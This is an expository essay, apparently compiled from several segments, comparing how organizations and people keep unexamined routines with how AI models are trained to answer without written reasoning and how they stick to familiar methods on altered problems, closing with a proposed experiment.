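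A single history cannot prove that the belief caused the failure. Polaroid might have failed anyway, because digital cameras earned thinner profits than instant film, electronics companies had advantages in making them, and Polaroid carried heavy debt. Writers also tend to choose such cases because they know how they ended, and other firms may have held on to an old business model just as stubbornly and done well. A stronger test would compare several firms with similar technical skills but different beliefs about where profits come from. The Polaroid case does show that one department can have the knowledge an organization needs while another keeps making decisions as if the organization lacked it.

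### Routines that change as people use them

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in 2003 that routines can change as people carry them out, so treating them as fixed is misleading. They distinguished people's general idea of a routine from the actions particular people take on a given day. Staff adapt to circumstances, so no two performances are identical, and some variations become part of how people understand the routine. If a flood closes the ring road and a dispatcher sends the lorries over the bridge, the next dispatcher may hear about it and treat the bridge as an option. *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, by Wollersheim and Heimeriks, reviews field studies of routines, including one of a technology firm whose planning routine was both persistent and flexible.

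Organizations may also learn routines for changing their routines. Wollersheim and Heimeriks tested this with 168 participants in an extended version of the card game. After the pairs had settled into a routine, the experimenters told them without warning to swap roles. Pairs in the condition designed to build a high capacity for adjustment used more appropriate sequences of moves than the other pairs and also deliberated more. A dissertation, *Organizational Routines and Adaptability*, argues that routines themselves can help a team adapt, because using them builds a shared system for storing and exchanging knowledge that the team can draw on in new tasks.

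These findings suggest that routines are not always rigid, but a routine can change without anyone checking its reasons. Staff adjust the parts that cause them trouble, which may not be the parts that are out of date. The lorry drivers may find a quicker lane on the ring road every year and never reconsider the bridge. They may also drop a step that seemed a nuisance but prevented a rare accident. Levitt and March are similarly wary of frequent small changes, because an organization that changes a routine again before it has understood the last change is likely to drift at random.

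### When to leave an unexplained rule alone

In 1929 the writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a gate across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton thought the reformer should first find out why somebody put it there. The haulage firm's new dispatcher can partly do this. If an old memo records the weak bridge, she can check the weight sign and see that this reason has gone. But a rule can acquire a second purpose after its first one disappears, and the memo would not record it. Perhaps a school opened beside the bridge ten years ago, and an earlier dispatcher promised the head teacher that the lorries would stay away.

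She may learn little from dropping the rule if it guards against something rare. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule matters. If it does, the firm has a 2% chance of a serious accident in each year without it. She drops the rule, and ten years pass without an accident. That would happen 82% of the time even if the rule mattered, so her estimate that it matters should fall only to 45%. She would learn nothing from ten accident-free years with the rule in force, because she would expect them whether or not it mattered. Levitt and March note that some organizations make up for such thin experience by working out how hypothetical events might have unfolded, although these imagined histories introduce errors of their own.

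Someone could use this argument to defend any rule, and a rule's age is weak evidence that it works, since useless steps can survive as long as useful ones. If the ring road adds an hour to every trip, the dispatcher has good reason to ask the council, the insurer and the school about the rule, since people outside the firm may remember a purpose that everyone inside it has forgotten. If none of them objects, she can send a few lorries over the bridge and see whether anyone complains. That would be a reasonable way to find out whether the firm was breaking a promise, because people would notice within days, but it would probably miss a danger that appears once in fifty years.

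## How are AI models trained to answer without deliberating, and how like human practice is it?

The haulage firm's later dispatchers inherited a schedule without learning the reasons for it. AI developers create a similar situation on purpose, because deliberating on every question takes time and computing power. They use a slow process to find good answers, then train a fast one to give those answers directly. Researchers published the main ways of doing this between 2017 and 2024, and developers have since extended them.

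### Search and imitation in a board game

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a program to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their method, expert iteration, has two parts. The expert is a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from a position before it chooses a move. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move from the position alone, without looking ahead. The program repeats four steps:

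1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those frequencies from the position.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice's preferences to decide which moves to search first.

The apprentice learns from how often the expert's search tried each move, but it never sees the lines of play that led the expert to prefer one. If the search tried one move 5,000 times and another 4,500 times, the apprentice can learn that the second is nearly as good. Networks trained on these frequencies were about 50 Elo points stronger than networks trained only on the chosen move, although both predicted the expert's choice about equally well.

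After four batches of 100,000 positions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which ran 10,000 simulations before every move. That is close to half, so the two were probably about equally strong. The search guided by the apprentice beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The full agent won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, the most recent publicly available champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations.

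Anthony and colleagues compare the network to human intuition (System 1, in the psychology of fast and slow thinking) and the search to explicit reasoning (System 2). The search can correct a bad intuition. Each move gets a bonus of 100*p*/(*n* + 1), where *p* is the network's preference for the move and *n* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a preference of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 tries and 0.05 after 999. The program adds this bonus to the move's win rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so the network's preference strongly affects the search at first but matters much less by the end. The search also tries every available move at least once, a safeguard that the chess players who missed the shorter mate lacked.

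AlphaGo Zero, the program that reached the highest level of play in Go, used an independently developed version of expert iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, the same way. These programs still search before each move, so their networks make deliberation more efficient but don't replace it.

### Keeping the answer and deleting the reasoning

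Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to replace deliberation altogether. They used one language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student, and compared the process to a new route to work that becomes "compiled" with repetition. Their procedure also has four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times by a slow method that writes intermediate text, such as rephrasing the question before answering it.
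2. If the answers agree well enough, the researchers keep the most common one. Otherwise they drop the question.
3. They discard the intermediate text.
4. They train the model to give the remaining answers directly.

Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the procedure uses agreement as a substitute for correctness. The table gives the model's accuracy on four tasks.

| Task | Direct answers before training | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
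|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the last-letter task, the student scored more than twice as high as its teacher after training on at most 200 examples. Some of the gain came from dropping questions on which the answers disagreed, since accuracy was only 87.5% without that step. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the slow method, and may have come simply from practice at the task.

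Training had the opposite result on school mathematics problems. After training on 7,461 questions with final answers, the model did no better than before. Only 57% of those answers were correct, but that can't be the main reason, because a model that had learned to reproduce them would have scored far above this one's 7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that such problems need a different kind of reasoning. Each problem requires its own intermediate numbers, and a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write them down.

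### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had more success with arithmetic by removing the reasoning gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, their model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. The researchers then delete the first token of the working and continue training until the model can manage without it. They repeat this until only the question and the answer are left.

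With this method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights (tiny by current standards), learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any working. It got 0% when it trained only on questions and answers. When it wrote out the steps, it got 100% but took 11 times as long.

The pace of removal mattered. The working for a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, and the researchers removed eight on each pass through the training data, so removing them all took about 31 passes. When they removed 16 per pass on seven-digit problems, the model's accuracy collapsed and did not fully recover. Anderson thought that gradual compilation protects people against missing checks. Deng and colleagues explain their model's behavior more mechanically, saying that each deletion suddenly changes the task and makes training unstable.

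A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 51% of school mathematics problems without written steps after training that gradually removed them. It solved 38% when trained only on answers and 68% when it wrote out its reasoning, so gradual removal preserved part of the benefit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the finished model no longer produces steps that people can inspect.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trained a second network to predict the internal states of a model that was reasoning. The paper compares the result to people who have internalized a concept so thoroughly that they go straight to the conclusion. The method reached 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for gradual removal.

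### Successors and current use

Several later methods let a model take intermediate steps internally, without writing them as words. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), only the final answer guides training in Coconut, while the whole course of the reasoning guides it in CODI and each step guides it in SIM-CoT. Such a model still works through intermediate results as it answers, so this is closer to deliberation that nobody can read than to a compiled procedure.

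*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct successor to Yu and colleagues' method. The model, SII-Decision-27B, chooses among listed options in about a tenth of a second. To make it, Duan, Lin and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.8-27B reason about each of 39,279 questions twice, and averaged the probabilities it gave the options at the end. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B to produce those averages immediately. Like the Hex apprentice, it learned how close the alternatives were as well as which was most probable.

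On a benchmark of 10,938 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 79.2%, almost the same as the original model with reasoning (79.5%). The original scored 73.8% when it wrote out its answers without reasoning. Training recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on recognising what a user wants or which emotion a text expresses, but a quarter or less on two sets of hard academic questions. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to weigh options at once but not to reproduce calculations that need intermediate results, which fits the failure on school mathematics two years earlier.

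Companies already offer fast models of this kind. Duan and colleagues tested one called Jev, whose developer has not published how it was trained, so it may not have learned from a reasoning model. When Jev chose each action in long tasks that required tools, the typical task took less time but the success rate fell. A small error rate matters more in such tasks. For example, if all 20 choices in a task must be right, a model that is right 95% of the time completes only 36% of the tasks.

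Many language models can also answer with or without reasoning first. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) explains that in the Qwen family, a developer can turn reasoning off by starting the model's reply with an empty, already closed reasoning section. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averages 63.1% on three mathematics competitions with reasoning on and 19.3% with it off. Reasoning is less clearly useful on easier material. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), it improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons but had mixed effects on Amazon reviews.

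Some recent training methods aim to make a model's reasoning shorter and more direct. In one form of self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as the correct solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that seeing the solution cut a model's average response from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. When they trained the model on 800 of these short, correct responses, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they trained it instead on 800 correct responses written without the solution, it scored 51.0%.

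The short responses left out expressions of doubt because the teacher model had access to the solution and so had little need for them. The student model, which didn't have the solution, still needed those expressions. This resembles how unused safety checks drop out in Anderson's theory. The short responses also left out much else, so the comparison doesn't show that losing the expressions of doubt caused the drop in performance. But performance also fell, though less sharply, when Kim and colleagues penalised only words of doubt in a different kind of training.

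Training a model to answer without reasoning can also lead it to write out more reasoning. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a method in which a teacher with reasoning on trains a student with reasoning off. The student's scores rose, but its responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long because it had started to reason in the part of the reply meant for the answer. A higher score in direct-answer mode is therefore weak evidence that a model has compiled its reasoning, unless its responses also stay short.

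### How similar is this to human practice?

The table compares these methods with Anderson's theory of how people compile knowledge.

| | A person who compiles a skill | A model trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps | Drop out as rules merge | Missing from the training examples, or removed gradually |
| Source of the reasoning | The same person | Another model, a search program, or the same model with reasoning on |
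| What learning changes | Two rules that were used one after the other become one | Many weights change slightly at the same time |
| Range of cases | Whatever the person meets in practice | Anything from a couple of hundred similar examples to hundreds of thousands of varied ones |
| Return to deliberation | Possible if the person notices a need and still remembers enough | Often available as a setting |
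| Correction | Failures that the person notices weaken the rule | Developers retrain the model |

The most important similarity is that neither a person nor a model needs to check something that never changed during practice, such as the weight of the lorries in the haulage example.

Whether the student model ever had the reasons for its answers depends on the training method. Yu and colleagues' student had written out the reasoning itself before the researchers discarded it, so it was more like a person who once used explicit reasons and no longer needs them than one who never learned them. The Hex expert provided only counts of simulated games, so its apprentice never had any stated reasons.

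Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, also differs from merging rules. In ACT, if an operator looks at the guard every time she pulls the lever, her compiled rule still requires the guard to be closed. A model trained by gradient descent may not learn this requirement, because it can fit the training examples equally well without it.

Training can weaken a check even when no example contradicts it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the haulage student scores the ring road as *s* = *b* + *wh*, where *h* is 1 for a heavy vehicle and 0 for a light one, *b* is a general preference for the ring road, and *w* is the effect of weight. The student chooses the ring road with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It starts with *b* = −2 and *w* = 4, so it sends 88% of heavy lorries and 12% of light vans by the ring road.

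Since every training example is a heavy lorry, each adjustment raises *b* and *w* by the same amount. By the time the score for heavy lorries has risen from 2 to 6, *b* is 0 and *w* is 6. The student now sends 99.8% of heavy lorries by the ring road, but also 50% of vans. A vehicle's weight affects its choice more than before, but it makes more mistakes with vans because its general preference for the ring road has also grown. A real model has far more parameters and may behave differently. Developers can also penalise a student for moving away from the original model, as Duan and colleagues did, but they measured the departure on the training questions. In this example those include no vans, so the penalty would not directly limit changes in how the student routes them.

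A developer who hears that the council has rebuilt the bridge can generate new examples and correct every copy of the model by retraining it, whereas the caller who learns Mary's new number may still dial the old one several times. But the caller's mistakes weaken her old rule, while a model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so it can repeat the same mistake until somebody notices and retrains it.

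None of this shows that similar behaviour has similar causes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on learning and games, also links learned responses to fast thinking and planning to slow thinking, but cautions that nobody knows how similar artificial and human thought processes are. The comparison is therefore more useful as a source of predictions to test on models than as evidence of shared causes.

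### Five predictions

1. **Narrower practice leads to more persistence.** As the contrast between Crooks and McNeil's students and strong chess players suggests, a model that trains on one kind of problem should keep giving the practised answer when the problem changes. Kim and colleagues found something similar with self-distillation, which harmed performance on unfamiliar mathematics problems more when they trained on fewer problems. The prediction could fail because models see far more varied cases than people do. Even a model with narrow final training has usually learned from an enormous range of text beforehand. A fair test would keep the number of training examples the same and change only their variety.

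2. **A condition that stayed constant in training goes unchecked.** The haulage student should send some light vans by the ring road, even if it used to send them over the bridge. The way gradient descent works could defeat this prediction, because it adjusts what a model already knows and may leave an old check largely intact. If the student in the calculation had started with *b* = −6 and *w* = 8, the same training would have raised the share of vans on the ring road only to about 2%. Testers should therefore measure how the model treats vans before training as well as after it.

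3. **The reasons a model states can differ from those that produced its answer.** Training on answers alone gives a model no practice in explaining them. When someone asks why it chose the ring road, it may give the explanation that usually accompanies such a choice, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did. Turning reasoning on doesn't settle the matter, because the model may then reach the same answer in another way. Retraining could defeat this prediction. Developers can change one part of the input at a time, see which changes alter the answer, and train the model to report those.

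4. **Deliberation survives if it stays in use.** Developers could keep reasoning in use, as doctors do when they explain diseases, by including it in some of the training examples. But a model may not need this, since its weights do not fade with time and its reasoning can often be switched back on. After Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, using rewards for correct answers, it scored 64.3% with reasoning on, compared with 63.1% before. They reported the best result from each training run, however, which could hide a later decline. Use alone may not be enough either, because Kim and colleagues' model practised reasoning throughout its training and still became worse at it.

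5. **Teaching the conditions and reasons helps mainly on unfamiliar cases.** A student that has learned only "ring road" and one that has also learned about the weight limit give the same answer for a heavy lorry. They differ when a van arrives, so a test made up of heavy lorries would suggest that the reasons were useless. Varied training could defeat this prediction by leaving few unfamiliar cases. If the examples already include vans, closed roads and rebuilt bridges, the student may work out the conditions from the answers alone. Teaching the reasons could also fail to change what the student does. Like the people who received only instruction in Berry and Broadbent's experiments, a model might recite the weight limit correctly while still sending the van the long way round.

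## Do AI models keep to a familiar method when the problem changes?

Most people who had practised the long water-jar method failed Luchins's extinction problem, although almost everyone without practice could solve it. Researchers can set language models a similar test by changing a few words of a well-known problem so that its usual solution no longer works. A model that answers as if nothing had changed is probably relying on the familiar version.

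*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models this way. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection from American school competitions. The usual method still solves the simple version, which in most cases just has different numbers. The hard version's wording is as close as possible to the original, but the usual method no longer solves it.

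In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. Only 20 of them fit, because any of the ten people can present second, and that person's two neighbours can present first and third in either order. The answer is 1/36.

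Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reasoned that all three people must be sitting together and answered 1/12. It had replaced the new condition with the old one. But it solved the problem in ten of 20 attempts, and only three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2024) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
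| GPT-4o (2024) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The drop on the hard versions overstates the effect of familiarity, because the students also made these problems more difficult. The study also had no control group of models that had never seen problems like those in MATH. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems whose easier versions the model could solve. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to an old method or assumption. Since o1-mini failed 60 of the hard problems, familiarity would explain at most about 24 of its failures, or 9% of the hard set.

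They also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which is rather like giving a person one set problem just before the test. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected 24 to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but misled them on many problems they had solved without it. Most models gained less than five percentage points overall.

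### When longer reasoning leads back to the familiar puzzle

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that longer reasoning often made these mistakes more common. Their test has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One alters a famous puzzle in which the number of breeding rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which a model treated as a typo.

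The table gives accuracy on the altered puzzles. The first four rows compare one model with its reasoning mode off and on, and the last two compare an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 65.9% | 65.6% |
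| DeepSeek V3 (2024) and R1 (2025) | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) and QwQ-32B (2025) | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Qwen3-32B usually took account of the puzzle's unusual condition and then abandoned it, so misreading explains few of the errors. According to a language model that judged the transcripts, Qwen3-32B's early reasoning took account of the puzzle's conditions in 96% of attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer.

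A reader might reasonably suspect a mistake in a breeding puzzle that mentions infertile rabbits. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding hints to follow the instructions as written, for example by saying that they contained no typing errors. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to between 36% and 43%. Like Luchins's warning not to be blind, they helped somewhat, but most of the failures remained. Cutting off the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising accuracy to 51%, but the same limit reduced accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

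These results complicate the fourth prediction, that deliberation survives if it stays in use. Qwen3's reasoning mode was in use, yet the model was more flexible without it. Anderson's theory allows for this, since people can acquire a mental set while still reasoning through each step. A developer who turns a model's reasoning back on may therefore get reasoning that sticks to the familiar method, at least with models of this generation.

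### A diagnosis that should change with one detail

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to medicine, with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a nearly identical trap case, in which a key detail is changed to point to a different disease. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath and a family history of collapsed lung. In the control case he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the trap case he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. The standard models in the study still tended to diagnose a collapsed lung.

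Their main measure, the bias trap rate, counts only the pairs in which the model diagnoses the control case correctly:

bias trap rate = trap cases given the control case's diagnosis / control cases diagnosed correctly

Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed about 2,884 control cases correctly. In the matching trap cases, it repeated the old diagnosis about 1,756 times (60.9%), gave the correct new one about 591 times, and named some other disease about 537 times. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis in 51.9% of such cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%. All three models are from 2025.

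The control cases were hard because Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable. A model that guessed between the two would repeat its first diagnosis half the time. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one of the two in a trap case, it chose the old diagnosis three times out of four, so guessing can't explain its errors. The measure doesn't establish whether the model could recognise an ordinary case of the second disease. A model that rarely diagnoses pulmonary embolism in any patient would also fail the trap, through lack of knowledge rather than rigidity.

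The trap cases seem sound. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked every pair, and at least two of the three had to agree that the trap case pointed to the new disease. Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them. Yet all three models failed many of the trap cases when they had to make the diagnosis themselves. Similarly, after Bilalić's chess players had seen a solution, they overestimated how many others would find it.

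Chen and colleagues report no meaningful relation between a model's size and its robustness. In the Qwen3 family, the bias trap rate was 54% for the model with 14 billion weights and 43% for those with 32 billion and 235 billion. In Lingshu, a family of medical models, it rose from 37% at 7 billion weights to 54% at 32 billion. They also argue that larger models form stronger expectations and so are more likely to overlook contrary evidence, but their finding of no relation counts against this. The rates are also hard to compare, because each model's rate covers only the control cases it solved, and the smaller Lingshu model solved just 15% of them.

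More structured reasoning did help. One system made Qwen3-32B list the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses, look up evidence that would distinguish between the possible diseases, and check what each disease should have caused. This reduced the bias trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%, and adding stored lessons from earlier cases reduced it further, to 33.8%. Because the system also searched the medical literature, some of the gain may have come from extra knowledge.

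### Riddles with the trick removed

Psychologists who study creative problem solving have found that a wrong answer blocks people more when it comes to mind easily. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) applied this idea to language models using puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort mixed-up clues into groups and some clues appear to belong together but don't. If the same is true of models, a model should fail an altered problem more often when it has memorized the original well.

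In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

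| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues measured memory by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. This is better evidence of a mental set than a drop in accuracy alone, because it links the failures to how well the model knew the original.

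However, a model that remembers a riddle doesn't always fail on an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a trick in 78% of the altered versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 3%. The experiment doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't show whether more deliberation would have helped Claude Opus 4.6, because Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used a reasoning mode.

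The human results are less comparable with the models' than they look. The study excluded eight answers because the person already knew the riddle, so the people in the table resemble Luchins's control group, while the models resemble his practised group. People who had memorized the original riddles might, like the models, have looked for a trick that was no longer there. A few of the altered riddles are also odd enough that a solver could reasonably suspect a trick, such as one that asks how a girl is using a book if she is reading it.

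### Practice within a single conversation

In these studies, the models learned the familiar method in training, which the researchers did not control. Researchers can control a model's prompt, so they can use it to give the model practice problems, much as Luchins did with people.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, did this with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add the left side and subtract 3. They followed these with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the two sevens cancel and the solver needs only to add 5 and 9. Both methods work on the second kind, as in Luchins's critical problems. They tested GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, with six problems in each condition.

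Practice on the long method mostly did no harm. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy on the shortcut problems rose from three out of six to four for both Llama models and stayed at four for GPT-4o. They took three steps to a correct answer with or without practice. Haq and colleagues interpret the models' use of more steps when writing out their reasoning as evidence of a mental set. But a mental set is an effect of earlier practice, which did not change the number of steps in this experiment. With six problems per condition, the results can't rule out a small effect of practice.

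Failed attempts can also make a model less likely to change strategy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools, in this case to search for documents. The agents received records of earlier failed searches or neutral records designed to control for the extra text. Eight of nine models were significantly less likely to change strategy after the failed searches. The effect was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and larger for a Qwen model, whose behavior had already changed sharply after two failed searches. This looks more like reluctance to give up on work already done. It differs from Einstellung, in which people persist with a method because it has worked.

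*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests a situation closer to the driver's closed bridge. The agent has many tools that do the same job, and the set of working tools changes without notice partway through a task. The paper reports that agents' responses are linked to their general capability. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool at least gets an error message, whereas the models that misread the cowboy riddle had no sign that anything was wrong.

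### Shortcuts in unwritten reasoning

None of these experiments tests reasoning that a model has learned to do without writing out the steps. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 (2019) from scratch on multi-step arithmetic problems. The models learned to solve them accurately without written steps, and even did well on some problems unlike those in training, but only if the training problems followed a fixed pattern. When the pattern varied, the models tended to rely on one version of it and could not generalize further.

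A fixed pattern could encourage a shortcut. Suppose every problem has the form a = 3, b = a + 4, c = b − 2, and asks for c. A model can keep a running total from left to right (3, then 7, then 5) without working out which letter depends on which. The running total no longer works if c = b − 2 comes before b = a + 4, because the value of b isn't yet known.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models learn implicit reasoning through shortcuts that work on similar patterns. This supports the second prediction, that models don't check a condition that stayed constant in training. It fits less well with the first, that narrower practice leads to more persistence, because varied training did not produce flexible models here. Variety may help only a model that can already solve the varied problems. These models also never learned to reason in writing, so they are closer to the driver's son, who learned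 the route by following her car, than to the driver.

How the training examples vary may also matter. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies models that judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. If provable conclusions tend to come with longer lists of statements, for example, a model can do well by counting words. Adding pairs of problems that look almost identical on such measures but have opposite answers greatly weakens these misleading correlations in the training data. For the haulage student, this would mean adding pairs of notices that differ only in the vehicle's weight, so that the heavy lorry takes the ring road and the van takes the bridge.

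Kim and colleagues' self-distillation experiment is one of the few to compare the same model before and after it learned to reason more briefly. The model got worse on unfamiliar problems, but those problems could be hard for many reasons, and Kim and colleagues did not check whether the model was applying a practised method that no longer worked.

### When an agent's goal changes

A model might also keep pursuing a goal that no longer matters, as overtrained rats do in devaluation tests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar in agents that learned from rewards. After training on one goal and then another, the agents chose between objects in unfamiliar situations. They still favored features of the first goal, even those absent from the second. For instance, an agent trained to seek red objects and then blue ones might still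 choose red.

This is weaker than a devaluation test, because the second stage only stopped rewarding the first goal and did not make it worthless. The analysis also covers training without distracting objects, so the agents may have had no chance to learn that the old features no longer led to reward. A cached value, like the rat's, would also stay high under those conditions.

The agents also learned less about a new feature when the two goals had another feature in common. If both goals were round, for example, the agent came to value roundness more and the new colour less than it would have otherwise. An old solution that still works can therefore keep an agent from learning what is new about its task, much as a routine that still gives good results can keep a firm from practising a better one.

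### An experiment that could isolate the cause

Most of these studies test finished models whose training data the researchers could not control, so they show that a model keeps to a familiar answer but not whether answer-only training caused it to. The comparisons in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* can't settle this either. Several only switch reasoning on or off in one model, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had extra training to reason at length, the opposite of learning to answer directly.

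A better experiment would start with one model, give copies of it different amounts of training on the same method, and test every copy on problems where that method fails. The problems should be new, because a model that recognises Luchins's water-jar problems might reproduce the result described in its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials based on classic psychology experiments, in which some effects appeared in language models only when the prompt named the experiment.

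The jar problem could be rewritten as a problem about a baker's balance. The baker has several copies of three weights, P, Q and R, and can put them on either pan to measure out an exact amount of flour. In the long method, the baker puts two Ps and a Q on one pan and an R on the other with the flour, which gives 2P + Q − R. In the short method, the baker puts a P and an R opposite the flour, which gives P + R.

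| Problem | Weights P, Q, R | Flour needed | Long method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 17, 6, 4 | 36 | 36 | 21 |
| Critical | 11, 7, 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 13, 6, 8 | 21 | 24 | 21 |

The model would have to state which weights go on which pan. A bare number would hide its method on the critical problems. The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Test the original model on all three types of problem, with reasoning on and off.
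2. Have it solve many set problems with reasoning, keep the correct answers and delete the reasoning.
3. Train separate copies on 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these answers. Add unrelated arithmetic so that every copy sees 10,000 examples in total.
4. Train one more copy on 10,000 answers to a mixture of all three types.
5. Test every copy on new problems of each type, again with reasoning on and off.

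The unrelated arithmetic separates the effect of practising one method from the effect of training in general. Crooks and McNeil had to deal with a similar confound, because students who solved more set problems also worked for longer. On the extinction problems, only answers that use the long method should count as persistence, because proposing some other wrong combination is a different kind of failure.

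| Result on the extinction problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Use of the long method rises with the dose, while the mixed-practice copy succeeds | Practising one method caused the persistence |
| Every copy fails with reasoning off, including the mixed-practice copy | The model cannot solve these problems without written steps |
| Use of the long method rises only with reasoning off | The model has kept its ability to deliberate |
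| Use of the long method also rises with reasoning on | Training changed how the model deliberates |

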